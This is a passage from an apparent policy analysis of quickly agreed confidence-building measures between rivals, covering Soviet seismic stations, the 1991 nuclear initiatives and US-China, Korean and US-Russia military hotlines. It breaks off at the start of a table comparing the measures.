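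The stations performed well technically. The two teams set off chemical explosions near the test site to check the instruments, and one with the force of ten tons of TNT showed up clearly 255 kilometres away, according to the *Executive Summary* of *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. The study also reports that an array in Norway had already recorded a Soviet test of 0.25 kilotons (250 tons of TNT) from 3,800 kilometres away. Stations inside the Soviet Union were therefore more useful for identifying an explosion than for detecting it. Earthquakes and bombs produce different mixtures of waves, and the difference is hard to read in a faint signal.

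Seismologists disagreed about how far these results could be extended. Charles Archambeau, the project's scientific adviser, and two colleagues had argued that 25 such stations inside the Soviet Union and 15 elsewhere could verify a one-kiloton limit, even if a tester muffled the explosion in a large cavity. The Office of Technology Assessment found no consensus on this, since three stations near one test site provided little evidence about the rest of such a large country.

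The data also helped in checking the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union had probably broken the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited tests to 150 kilotons. Rock beneath the Kazakh site absorbs less of an explosion's energy than rock beneath Nevada, so a Soviet test looks larger from a distance than an American one of the same size. Analysts who corrected too little for this overestimated the size of Soviet tests. Other researchers had already found most of the error, but the new stations could measure the absorption directly by recording American tests whose size the American government knew. By May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

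The project also affected American politics quickly. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. The *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) credits the stations with helping to persuade moderate members. Congress dropped the measure that autumn, just before the Reykjavik summit. NRDC is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but the vote shows why an administration that wanted to keep testing would dislike the stations.

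The stations lasted longer than many official arrangements. In June 1987 NRDC and the Academy agreed to replace the first three with five new ones more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site, far enough away that the Soviet military could let them run during tests, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data*. In 1988 an American research consortium took over with government money. In 1990 the treaty's new verification protocol designated three sites for American measurements, and two of them, Arti and Obninsk, were the consortium's, according to Cochran's Senate testimony, *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (1990).

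Private scientists could take the place of negotiators here because neither government had to concede anything by letting them go ahead. Moscow could present the stations as scientific research and close them if they became awkward, and Washington could disown them. Although the scientists were private, either government could have stopped the project in June with a single refusal. Before leaving for Moscow, Cochran and NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, briefed the deputy secretary of state, John Whitehead, who wrote back asking them to keep American policy in mind but did not tell them to stay at home. They also needed an export licence to ship the equipment.

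### The official experiment of 1988

The two governments soon ran an experiment of their own. The 1974 treaty was still unratified, largely because they could not agree on how to measure each other's tests. The Americans wanted CORRTEX, which calculates a bomb's yield from the speed of the shock wave through the rock within a few tens of metres of the explosion. That requires the other side's technicians to work at the test shaft. The Soviets preferred seismology, and argued that CORRTEX could be wrong by a factor of two or more if the host misled the visitors about the rock or the position of the equipment.

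The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try both methods of measuring yield on real explosions instead of arguing further. Weapons scientists from both countries joined the diplomats in Geneva in 1987, and the two leaders endorsed a Joint Verification Experiment at the Washington summit that December. The foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement at the Moscow summit at the end of May 1988, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Eleven weeks later, on 17 August, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The governments also told each other the yields of five earlier tests, so seismologists on both sides could check their estimates against them.

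The White House treated the result as a win for its own method. Its statement of 14 September (Reagan Library, 1988) called CORRTEX effective and nonintrusive and urged Moscow to accept its routine use. The protocols that Bush and Gorbachev signed on 1 June 1990 gave both methods equal weight. The treaty took effect on 11 December 1990 (Atomic Archive), more than sixteen years after it was signed.

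Cochran agreed that the protocols would work but thought they were hardly needed, since seismology was by then accurate enough. He told the Senate that the Reagan administration had insisted on CORRTEX to take the momentum out of the campaign for a complete test ban. The best evidence for this is an article that Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, published in the month of the Semipalatinsk test. Gaffney wrote that the more time the governments spent on measuring large explosions, the easier it would be to "stave off" demands for a full ban. The experiment did what the governments asked of it and the treaty took effect, but for some of the officials involved, a quick technical success was useful because it put off a larger agreement.

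The experiment also produced little that outsiders could use. Two years later the American government still kept the results classified, although Moscow did not object to releasing them.

### Two speeches in eight days, 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would scrap all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range battlefield weapons such as nuclear artillery shells. It would also take nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines and cut its nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with pledges that largely matched these. Early in 1992 Boris Yeltsin repeated Gorbachev's pledges for Russia and went somewhat further on air-launched weapons.

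These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives show how fast rivals can move if each simply announces what it will do. They reduced weapons and gave neither side a new way to see what the other was doing, so they were not confidence-building measures in the strict sense.

The main reason for haste was fear of losing control of Soviet nuclear weapons. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and the country was breaking up with thousands of small, portable nuclear weapons spread across its republics. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a nationalist coalition with an armed wing, had already tried to seize some. Moscow had begun moving the weapons back to Russia before Bush spoke, but had not finished. Bush's speech gave Gorbachev a reason to do quickly and publicly what his own generals also wanted.

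Very few people prepared the announcements. Bush's team kept the State Department out until the last moment, and a handful of defence and foreign ministry officials drafted the Soviet reply. The Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed eliminating every short-range nuclear weapon at sea, but civilian officials in the Pentagon insisted on keeping many of the cruise missile warheads in storage. Those warheads stayed there until the Obama administration decided to retire them.

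The eight-day exchange also built on proposals that Gorbachev had made years before, according to the National Security Archive (2016), which published declassified papers on the episode. Bush therefore had good reason to expect a favourable answer, and the cuts he chose made sense for American forces even without one. A negotiation would have been much slower. The treaty on long-range missiles that the two presidents had signed that July had taken about nine years, and the Soviet Union would dissolve in less than three months.

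### What it cost to leave out verification

In his reply, Gorbachev proposed negotiating a binding and verifiable treaty on the same weapons, which Bush had not done in his speech. The United States was not ready for such talks, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved. The pledges therefore remained without inspections or a data exchange.

The presidents had also not defined "central storage", where both sides had promised to move some warheads. The Americans took it to mean depots far from the bases where ships and launchers were. The Russians took it to mean any depot run by the defence ministry department that looks after nuclear weapons. Some of those depots are on naval bases, so a warhead could be in central storage a short drive from the submarine that would carry it. In 2007 the head of that department, General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said that Russia no longer kept such weapons on its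 ships but could put them back "if necessary".

The pledges were also percentages of an undeclared total. Russia has said since 2004 that it cut its short-range weapons by 75 percent, but without a starting figure outsiders can't work out how many remain. Sokov and Potter cite an unofficial estimate of nearly 22,000 Soviet weapons in 1991, which would leave about 5,000. In 1997 the two sides began exchanging their percentages through a NATO-Russia council, but stopped in 1999 over the war in Kosovo.

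It even became hard to tell whether Russia had finished its cuts. Both governments missed their original deadlines, and the United States completed its cuts in 2003, five years late. In spring 2004 Russian diplomats said their cuts were "almost complete". Six months later the foreign ministry called the pledges a goodwill gesture that did not bind Russia. Sokov and Potter think Russia nevertheless completed the cuts two or three years after that. In February 2018, without being asked, the foreign ministry said that the initiatives "remain fully relevant for us today".

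Sokov and Potter still judge the initiatives a success, with good reason. The two countries gave up at least 25,000 weapons, more than any treaty has removed, and kept doing so through several bad periods in their relations. But the cuts were easy to promise because both governments wanted to be rid of most of these weapons. The lack of verification did little harm at first but became a problem when Russia grew interested in short-range weapons again. Russia now has missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, some at bases with nuclear depots nearby, and the 1991 pledges give other governments no way to find out which warheads are there.

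American presidents have tried parallel announcements again, with less success. In November 2001 George W. Bush proposed cutting long-range weapons by two-thirds without a formal agreement. Putin accepted the cut but wanted a treaty, and got a very short one the next May. In January 2013 Barack Obama suggested that he and Putin jointly declare a lower limit on long-range warheads, partly to avoid a Senate vote. Moscow refused to discuss it unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Parallel announcements save time when the rival already wants the result, but Russia did not want a lower limit in 2013.

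### Twenty days over Syria, 2015

On 30 September 2015, Russia began bombing in Syria, where an American-led coalition was already bombing the Islamic State group. The two sides had different allies and targets, and neither planned to leave. With both flying over the same small country, pilots on either side might mistake an approaching jet for an attacker.

The US and Russian militaries negotiated directly. They held the third round of talks by secure video on 14 October, according to DW's *US, Russia near Syria air safety deal* (2015), so nobody had to wait for delegations to travel. Senior defence officials signed a memorandum of understanding on 20 October, twenty days after the first Russian strikes. It took effect immediately, according to the *Statement from Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Memorandum of Understanding* (Cook, 2015), issued the same day.

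The US-Russian memorandum on air safety in Syria is an example of deconfliction, practical coordination that keeps forces in the same area from colliding without making them partners. Crews had to behave professionally and use agreed radio frequencies. Ferdinando (2015) reported in *US, Russia sign memorandum on air safety in Syria* that a communications line on the ground linked the two militaries and that a working group would meet to deal with problems. Inside Defense reported that the rules covered drones as well as piloted aircraft, and that the ground line was a backup. Officers wrote the rules so that crews would seldom need to talk to each other.

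The memorandum was quick to write mainly because it did not address the war itself. It set no zones for either air force and provided for no sharing of targets or intelligence. Cook said that Washington disagreed with Russia's strategy but "at a minimum" could agree on safe flying (Derechos, *U.S., Russia sign memorandum on safe flight operations over Syria*, 2015). Domestic politics would have prevented either government from endorsing the other's bombing, but both could sign an agreement that didn't require it.

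Russia insisted on keeping the text secret, as The Washington Times (2015) reported. This may have made signing easier, since neither side had to defend particular clauses in public, but outsiders cannot check whether a given close pass broke the rules. When reporters asked Cook what a "safe distance" was, he said that anything "threatening or hostile" could be a violation. This standard is about as loose as the 1972 rules for ships, though the secret text may contain figures that he would not give.

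The rules bound coalition and Russian crews, but not the Syrian air force, which was on Russia's side in the war, or anyone firing from the ground. Aircraft also avoid each other for many reasons, so the absence of collisions would prove little about the memorandum. The best sign that both militaries found it useful is that it was still in place three years later. In October 2018, Sokov and Potter called it the only mechanism the two countries had to stop such air confrontations from escalating. That overlooks INCSEA, which was still in force but did not apply inland, where the two air forces were meeting every day.

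Immediate danger made this memorandum possible without the months of preparation that INCSEA had needed. By October 2015 no official in either defence ministry could argue that the problem was hypothetical, and each day without rules put each ministry's own pilots at risk. The 1972 rules probably helped too, since officers on both sides already knew what a professional intercept should look like.

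### New Year's Eve in Colorado

Many older computers stored the year as two digits, and nobody was quite sure what they would do when 99 turned into 00. The worst case for most owners was a payroll failure, but for the United States and Russia it was a warning system that reported nonexistent missiles, or screens that went blank at midnight and left officers guessing why.

Edward Warner, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks, said in February 1999 that the computer problem posed no danger of an accidental launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and a critic of American nuclear policy, thought the odds of a false signal causing a launch were higher than usual but expected the systems to fail safely, according to The Washington Times (1999). The centre was an inexpensive precaution against something both sides considered improbable. The Dutch magazine Computable reported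 that it was meant mainly to reassure the American public.

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had already agreed in September 1998 to create a permanent joint warning centre in Russia. It could not be ready before the end of 1999, so Washington proposed a temporary one in Colorado Springs, and Russia accepted in February (Garamone, 1999, *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*). A month later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, and Russia walked out of the talks in protest. It returned after the bombing ended, and the defence ministers, William Cohen and Igor Sergeyev, signed the agreement in Moscow on 13 September.

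That left 108 days before the joint watch was due to start. The Americans put the centre on an existing air force base, Peterson, and finished testing it in late November, according to the Arms Control Association, which expected eighteen Russian officers to arrive on 21 December. From 30 December, Russian and American officers were to sit together around the clock, watching data from American radars and from satellites that detect the heat of a launch. If a screen in Russia falsely showed an attack, the Russian officers in Colorado could check these independent sensors and tell Moscow that they showed no missiles.

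The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* counted nineteen Russian officers on duty that night, and noted that the two governments were quarrelling bitterly over Russia's war in Chechnya at the time. The date passed without a nuclear scare. Warning systems on both sides kept working through midnight, so the centre never had to do its job, and nobody knows how much weight Moscow would have given a Russian officer's call from Colorado if its own systems had raised an alarm.

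The date put pressure on both governments to agree, because an agreement would be worthless after it and neither side could postpone it to gain leverage. It also kept the commitment small. Russia was sending a group of officers abroad for a few weeks, and even if the arrangement turned out badly, it would be over by the middle of January. Russia's walkout over Kosovo in the spring shows the limits of this pressure, because Russia was willing to lose months while the date was still far off.

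### The centre near Moscow that never opened

American officials hoped that the weeks in Colorado would lead to the permanent centre, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*. At first they seemed to be right. On 4 June 2000 Clinton and the new Russian president, Putin, signed a memorandum on a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, gives its purpose as preventing a launch caused by a false warning. The centre would exchange launch data continuously and hold the advance notices of missile and space launches that the two countries planned to exchange, according to FAS.

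The two governments picked a building for the new centre on the outskirts of Moscow. Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction work. The presidents had settled the American staff's legal privileges in a separate statement on the day they signed, but they had not settled tax or liability. In 2001 Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, said the centre could open for testing at the end of 2002 if diplomats resolved these issues within two months, according to Fox News (2015). The diplomats missed that deadline. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance* later described the centre as "currently non-operational", and it never opened.

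The Colorado centre was easier to set up partly because the Americans used their own base, equipment and sensors in 1999. Nothing had to be valued by Russian customs, and no Russian court could be asked to decide who was liable for an accident. A permanent centre on Russian soil raised both issues, and they were worth contesting because any terms the lawyers accepted would apply for years and might be cited in other projects.

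Taxes and liability don't seem enough to explain the delay, though, because governments usually find a way to pay for something they badly want. A year's delay did neither side any visible harm. After 1 January 2000 there was no particular date on which lacking a joint centre would be embarrassing, and the ordinary warning systems had just come through the night everybody had worried about. The Colorado centre may even have hurt its successor by removing the sense of urgency.

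The permanent centre would probably have been the more useful of the two, because the Russian officers in Colorado had only looked at American data. Blair had found that the American and Russian warning systems would perform 20 to 70 percent better together than separately, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes*. The United States had the better satellites, while Russia had radars from the Baltic to Azerbaijan that could see launches from the Middle East.

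## When have quickly agreed channels failed?

The permanent warning centre near Moscow failed before it opened. Other channels opened on time and passed their tests, but did not help in a crisis. Four causes recur, often two or three together: the governments never agreed what the channel was for, whoever answered had no authority to say anything, one government stayed silent on purpose, or the rules helped one side much more than the other.

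An unclear purpose is a design failure that better drafting could prevent. A lack of authority is partly a design failure too, though no drafter can change how a foreign government makes decisions. Deliberate silence is a failure of political will. Lopsided rules involve both kinds of failure, because negotiators write them but the side that gains least decides whether to drop them.

| Channel | Agreed | Test | What happened | Main cause |
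|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China maritime talks | January 1998 | Aircraft collision, 2001 | Played no part | No agreed purpose |
| US-China leaders' telephone | April 1998 | Embassy bombing, 1999 | Jiang refused Clinton's call for days | Silence as a signal |
| US-China defence telephone | February 2008 | Balloon shootdown, 2023 | China's minister refused the call | Silence as a signal |
| US-China promise on commercial hacking | September 2015 | Worsening relations from 2017 | Hacking revived | No agreed purpose, then lost will |
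| Korean telephone lines | From 1971 | Repeated crises | North Korea stopped answering | Silence as a signal |
| Korean military agreement | September 2018 | Satellite launch, 2023 | Both sides dropped it | Rules that favoured one side |
| US-Russia line on Ukraine | March 2022 | Missile in Poland, 2022 | Nobody used it | Narrow purpose, junior staff |

### An agreement to hold meetings

In December 1996, nine months after a military confrontation over Taiwan, American officials gave China's defence minister a draft agreement on safety at sea and in the air, according to Thayer (2012). On 19 January 1998 the U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense (1998) signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which took effect that day.

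The Chinese and American militaries agreed only to talk. Delegations led by an admiral or general would meet once a year for two or three days, on an agenda both sides had accepted. They could discuss how ships should communicate at sea, but the agreement set no rules for encounters between ships, specified no radio frequencies or signals, and provided no way to reach the other side quickly. Either side could ask for a special meeting after an incident, but the other had to consent. Unlike the officers at INCSEA's yearly reviews, the delegations had no rules to judge an incident by until 2014, when the two governments added non-binding memoranda on behaviour at sea and on notice of major military activities.

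On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided over the South China Sea, killing the fighter's pilot, Wang Wei. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, and China held the plane's 24 crew members for eleven days, as the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* recounts.

Admiral Dennis Blair, who headed US Pacific Command, told The Wire China (2026) that a few weeks before the collision he had sent the defence attaché in Beijing to warn the Chinese military that its pilots were flying dangerously close. The attaché delivered the warning, but Blair never found out whether it went beyond that meeting. After the collision, the Chinese foreign ministry took no calls from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, until about nine that evening. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China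 conundrum* repeats a claim that President Bush tried twelve times to reach President Jiang Zemin and failed.

Much of this was confusion. Blair learned at a seminar in Beijing some years later that officials on Hainan had sent the capital five reports of the collision, including one each from the navy, the army and the provincial governor, and that they all differed. Chinese participants confirmed to him that the leadership had not worked out what to do. A Hoover Institution paper raises the possibility that the military lied to the party about Wang's flying, but says the question may be unanswerable. A better telephone link would not have helped much that Sunday, because nobody in Beijing yet had an agreed account to give.

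Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, a study for the U.S. Naval War College, blames the design of the 1998 agreement. Rules modeled on INCSEA would have given the two pilots working radio frequencies and codes, whereas Wang had only hand signals that the American crew couldn't interpret. They would also have let the two headquarters exchange messages during the incident and let officers meet privately afterwards to establish what had happened. But Griffiths concedes that ordinary good airmanship would have prevented the collision, and that real-time communication would not have helped much in the incidents that followed.

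A December 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute took that concession further and suggested that a Chinese INCSEA was hardly necessary, because the two militaries had by then agreed to most of the mechanisms that made the original work. If so, the faults of 1998 were largely repaired within two decades, and the failures since then have had more to do with a lack of will.

### Telephones that ring

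The leaders' telephone link followed in April 1998, three months after the maritime agreement. Its first test came in May 1999, when American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo. Jiang refused to take President Clinton's call for several days and suspended military contacts, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026).

In the early 2000s American officials began asking for a second link, between the two defence ministries, and China agreed in February 2008. According to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), one capital asks for a call or video conference between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours to respond, though they can talk immediately. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings, but that when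 an American called about anything more sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and then nothing happened.

In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* in the South China Sea. When the Americans phoned the Chinese military, "no one answered. It just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy. The two militaries did not talk until about 24 hours later.

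The link between the Chinese and American defence ministries has failed partly because of its design. The ministries can use it only to arrange a conversation, so when one side declines, the other cannot deliver its message. A message on the Moscow-Washington hotline, by contrast, reaches the other leader even if he never replies. Freeman and McFarland endorse a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text line on which a junior officer could acknowledge a message without answering it. That would help because a Chinese official who spoke to a foreign government without instructions could face charges of foreign influence.

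The link has worked at least once. In the autumn of 2020 Beijing misread a series of American moves as possible preparation for an attack on Chinese outposts in the South China Sea, according to International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022). The Pentagon learned of this worry through unofficial talks between retired officers and scholars. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, therefore knew what to address when he used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump was not going to manufacture a crisis before the election.

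On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call, but the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refused. China maintained that the balloon was a civilian research craft. Jiang (2023), in *China rejects US' phone call proposal*, reports the defence ministry's explanation that the attack was "irresponsible and seriously wrong" and set a bad precedent, and that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

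The equipment and the 48-hour rule were the same in both cases. In 2020 China feared an attack, and the caller could offer reassurance. In 2023 the American action was already over, so Wei had little to learn from Austin's account of it, and refusing the call let him show anger without losing anything. This suggests that willingness to talk matters more than design for this link. Two cases are limited evidence, though, and Milley's call also had unofficial help.

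### Why Beijing resists safer encounters

In December 2020, weeks after Milley's reassurance, Chinese officers failed to dial in to three days of maritime safety talks, The Diplomat (2020) reported. The 1998 agreement requires a side that can't take part to give written notice. Admiral Phil Davidson, the American commander in the region, called the absence proof that China "does not honor its agreements". But the agreement also requires both sides to approve the agenda, and the Chinese navy accused the Americans of insisting on their own.

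China mainly objects to the activity that the rules would make safer. American aircraft and ships regularly gather intelligence close to the Chinese coast, in places where Washington holds that international law allows them. China wants them to leave, and in this view a code of conduct would protect them and encourage more such missions.

Li Shangfu, who succeeded Wei as defence minister, asked a conference in Singapore in June 2023 why dangerous encounters always happened near China and never near other countries, Breaking Defense reported. Days earlier, the United States had complained that a Chinese fighter flew directly in front of one of its reconnaissance planes. Li said the best way to prevent such incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away, and added, "Mind your own business," according to PBS. That March, the foreign minister, Qin Gang, had said that no number of guardrails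 would prevent a derailment if Washington kept speeding down the wrong path, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

The argument has some force. INCSEA made surveillance safer for both navies, but American forces operate near China far more than Chinese forces operate near the United States, so the same rules would mainly protect Americans. According to Crisis Group, Washington wants predictability for its forces, while Beijing withholds it to discourage them from coming.

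Withholding it has not stopped the flights, though. The Americans suspended them for only a couple of months after the 2001 collision. When the flights resumed, with fighters close by, Blair found the Chinese pilots much better disciplined than before, even though there was no new agreement. Beijing's ambiguity may have reduced the number of flights, but nobody can measure that. China's own navy now sails much further from home, which could give it the kind of interest in mutual rules that the Soviet navy acquired.

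Some Chinese writers also treat a crisis as something to use. In Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, Amanda Hsiao discusses two Chinese scholars, Zhang Tuosheng and Chen Xiancai, who considered the 1996 Taiwan crisis well managed because China's show of force had deterred its opponents. A government that sees escalation as a tool will not want a telephone call to end a crisis early. According to a 2023 commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, taking the call may also look like giving in, especially when Beijing blames Washington for the crisis.

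Wuthnow warns against reading too much into the views of civilian scholars, which China's senior officers may not share. Zhang himself has repeatedly called for more hotlines. Other Chinese academics cite China's weakness rather than its ambition. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced and that China, as the weaker side, can't risk being as open. Any of these motives would explain the unanswered calls, but we can't tell from the calls alone which mattered most.

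### Talks that stop and start

China has usually cut military contacts during a crisis and then negotiated new ones afterwards. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled three sets of defence talks, including maritime talks. Lloyd Austin, the US defense secretary, and Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could not reach their Chinese counterparts. China never formally suspended the military telephone link, but Karson and Koh point out in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the other cancellations made it effectively unusable.

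Washington has done the same. It suspended military contacts in 1989 after the killings around Tiananmen Square, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, and it called off Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing over the balloon. In 2023 China listed arms sales to Taiwan, close reconnaissance and American sanctions on Li as obstacles to resuming high-level talks, according to South China Morning Post's *China spells out ‘obstacles’ to resuming high-level military talks with the US*. A ministry spokesman said lower-level contact had never stopped.

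President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore the talks when they met in California in November 2023. At the next maritime meeting, officials reviewed specific incidents from recent years, according to Joint Base San Antonio, an American military site. The two militaries met again in Hawaii in November 2025 and in late May 2026. Jiang (2026) reports in *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* that at the latest meeting they assessed how well each side had followed the 2014 rules, and that China repeated its objection to reconnaissance.

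The Chinese-American meetings now resemble the INCSEA reviews more than the bare consultations of 1998, but they are still much easier to stop. The INCSEA reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, whereas one politician's trip to Taiwan stopped the Chinese-American meetings for more than a year. That is a reason for caution about the memorandum on AI incidents that China and the United States pledged in September 2026.

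### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

For years American companies had accused Chinese hackers of stealing designs and business plans and passing them to Chinese competitors. At the end of August 2015, less than a month before Xi Jinping's state visit, The Washington Post reported that the White House was preparing sanctions. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the party's security chief, to Washington for about four days of talks with American officials. On 25 September Xi and President Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline on cybercrime.

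Hacking did fall measurably afterwards, but the decline had begun earlier. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, reviewed 72 groups that the company believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. Since early 2013 they had broken into 262 networks, 182 of them belonging to American organisations. The monthly number of active intrusions fell from between 60 and 70 in 2014 to fewer than ten after the autumn of 2015, in Lawfare's reading of the company's chart. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 percent in two years.

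FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking, and companies had been exposing Chinese units in detail since early 2013. Xi was also bringing the military's hackers under central control and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain. FireEye credits all of these and treats the promise as one event among many. Intrusions dropped again just before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment, and the threat of sanctions probably helped.

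The figures have weaknesses. FireEye could count only the intrusions it could see, mostly in its customers' networks, and hackers whose methods had just been published had good reason to hide better. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) compares 13 groups active after the promise with the 60 to 70 that researchers tracked in 2013, but the 13 include only groups that broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

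After September 2015, the 13 groups got into semiconductor firms, a health organisation and an American technology company, where one group gathered files on navigation software. FireEye found no coordinated change in how the groups worked, which is evidence against a single order from the top to stop. It was also unclear which intrusions broke the promise, because Xi and Obama had banned only theft for commercial gain. Navigation software, for example, is useful to both an air force and a rival manufacturer. To show a breach, an investigator would need to know what happened to the files after they reached China.

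The hacking later increased again. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the 2015 agreement. The following month American prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computers, and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing called the charges fabricated. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Chinese leaders had less to lose from another dispute.

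The unclear line between commercial and military spying was a design fault, though perhaps an unavoidable one, since the United States wanted to keep spying for its own security. The revival of spying looks more like a loss of will. The promise held best while Beijing believed that sanctions might follow, and the ministerial talks and the hotline could not create that pressure.

### Cut lines in Korea

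The Red Cross societies of North and South Korea installed a telephone line between the two countries in September 1971 at Panmunjom, on the border. The North has cut or ignored its lines to the South many times since, including in 1976, 2008, 2010, 2013 and 2016. In June 2020 it cut them because activists in the South were sending leaflets across the border, and a week later it blew up the office where the two governments' liaison staff had worked. It restored the lines in July 2021, stopped answering two weeks later over joint US-South Korean military exercises, and resumed that October. In April 2023 it stopped answering again, though South Korean officers kept making their routine morning and evening calls.

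These lines have always had people to answer them. In October 2024 the North Korean army telephoned the American-led UN Command to announce that it was about to fortify the border, and said it was calling to avoid an accidental clash. Pyongyang understood the purpose of a notification and was willing to give one to Washington, while ignoring Seoul to send the South a message.

The loss of the communication lines mattered in September 2020, when North Korean soldiers shot dead a South Korean official who had drifted into northern waters. The South's military had picked up signs that the North had found him, but with the lines cut, it could not ask for his return directly. Kim Jong Un apologized three days later through the two intelligence services, so the governments could still talk when the North wanted to.

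The military agreement of September 2018 was much more ambitious. The defence ministers signed it in Pyongyang less than five months after Kim and President Moon Jae-in first met. It stopped artillery drills and large field exercises within five kilometres of the border, created buffer zones at sea, and banned military flights near the border, with the ban on fixed-wing aircraft extending up to 40 kilometres on either side. Each army emptied eleven guard posts and let the other's soldiers walk across to inspect them.

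South Korean critics argued that the flight ban hurt their side more, because the South relied on reconnaissance aircraft to watch the North's artillery and the North had few good ones. The agreement also provided for a joint military committee, which could have dealt with complaints as the INCSEA reviews did. The committee never met, so South Korea had nowhere to raise the 17 clear violations it had counted by the end of 2022, most of them from that year.

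In November 2023 the North launched a spy satellite. The next day Seoul suspended the flight ban, the part of the agreement it had always liked least, and a day later Pyongyang abandoned the whole agreement. The South suspended the rest in June 2024, after the North sent hundreds of balloons of rubbish across the border. The agreement's design faults, its lopsided rules and missing committee, probably didn't decide the outcome. Kim had lost interest in the South after his talks with President Trump collapsed in 2019, and a committee can't meet if one side refuses to attend. In August 2025 a new South Korean president, Lee Jae-myung, promised to restore the agreement in stages.

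### A line for the war in Ukraine

The United States and Russia set up a military hotline within about a week of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Pentagon wanted to avoid accidental clashes in NATO airspace or on the ground. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that staff officers ran the line, which linked US European Command with the Russian defence ministry, and that the Russians had answered when the Americans tested it.

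By late November, the United States and Russia had used their military hotline once, according to Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far*, although a Russian speaker in Germany tested it twice a day. The Americans had called to express concern about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. That was close to a use they had ruled out in March, when a senior official said the hotline was not an "all-purpose complaint line".

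No one used the line on 15 November, when a missile killed two people in Poland. An American official had earlier imagined using it if a Russian missile crossed into NATO airspace, but this was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile, so the officer in Moscow may have had little to explain. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea, and the defence ministers themselves spoke the next day. A staff officer could confirm where an aircraft was but had no authority to settle a dispute over why it was there.

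The American-Russian military line for Ukraine was little used, but that doesn't make it a failure. Alexander Vershbow, a former American ambassador to Moscow, contrasted it with the much busier line for Syria. American forces stayed out of the fighting in Ukraine, so the kind of accident the line was meant to prevent seldom came close to happening.

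## Why was deep trust not needed?

In most of these cases a government risked very little by taking part, even if its rival was dishonest. This largely explains why bitter rivals could agree so fast. It explains much less about which measures later helped, because the channels that failed in a crisis were just as low-risk to set up. Each set of dates in the table gives, in order, the first serious proposal, acceptance in principle, signature and first day of operation. The last six rows are measures that failed, faded or saw little use.

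| Measure | Trigger | Four dates | Cost | Secrets revealed | Verification needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington hotline | Cuban missile crisis | Dec 1962; Apr 1963; Jun 1963; Aug 1963 | Leased circuits, operators on shift | Almost none | None | Eleven known Cold War uses, with mixed effects |
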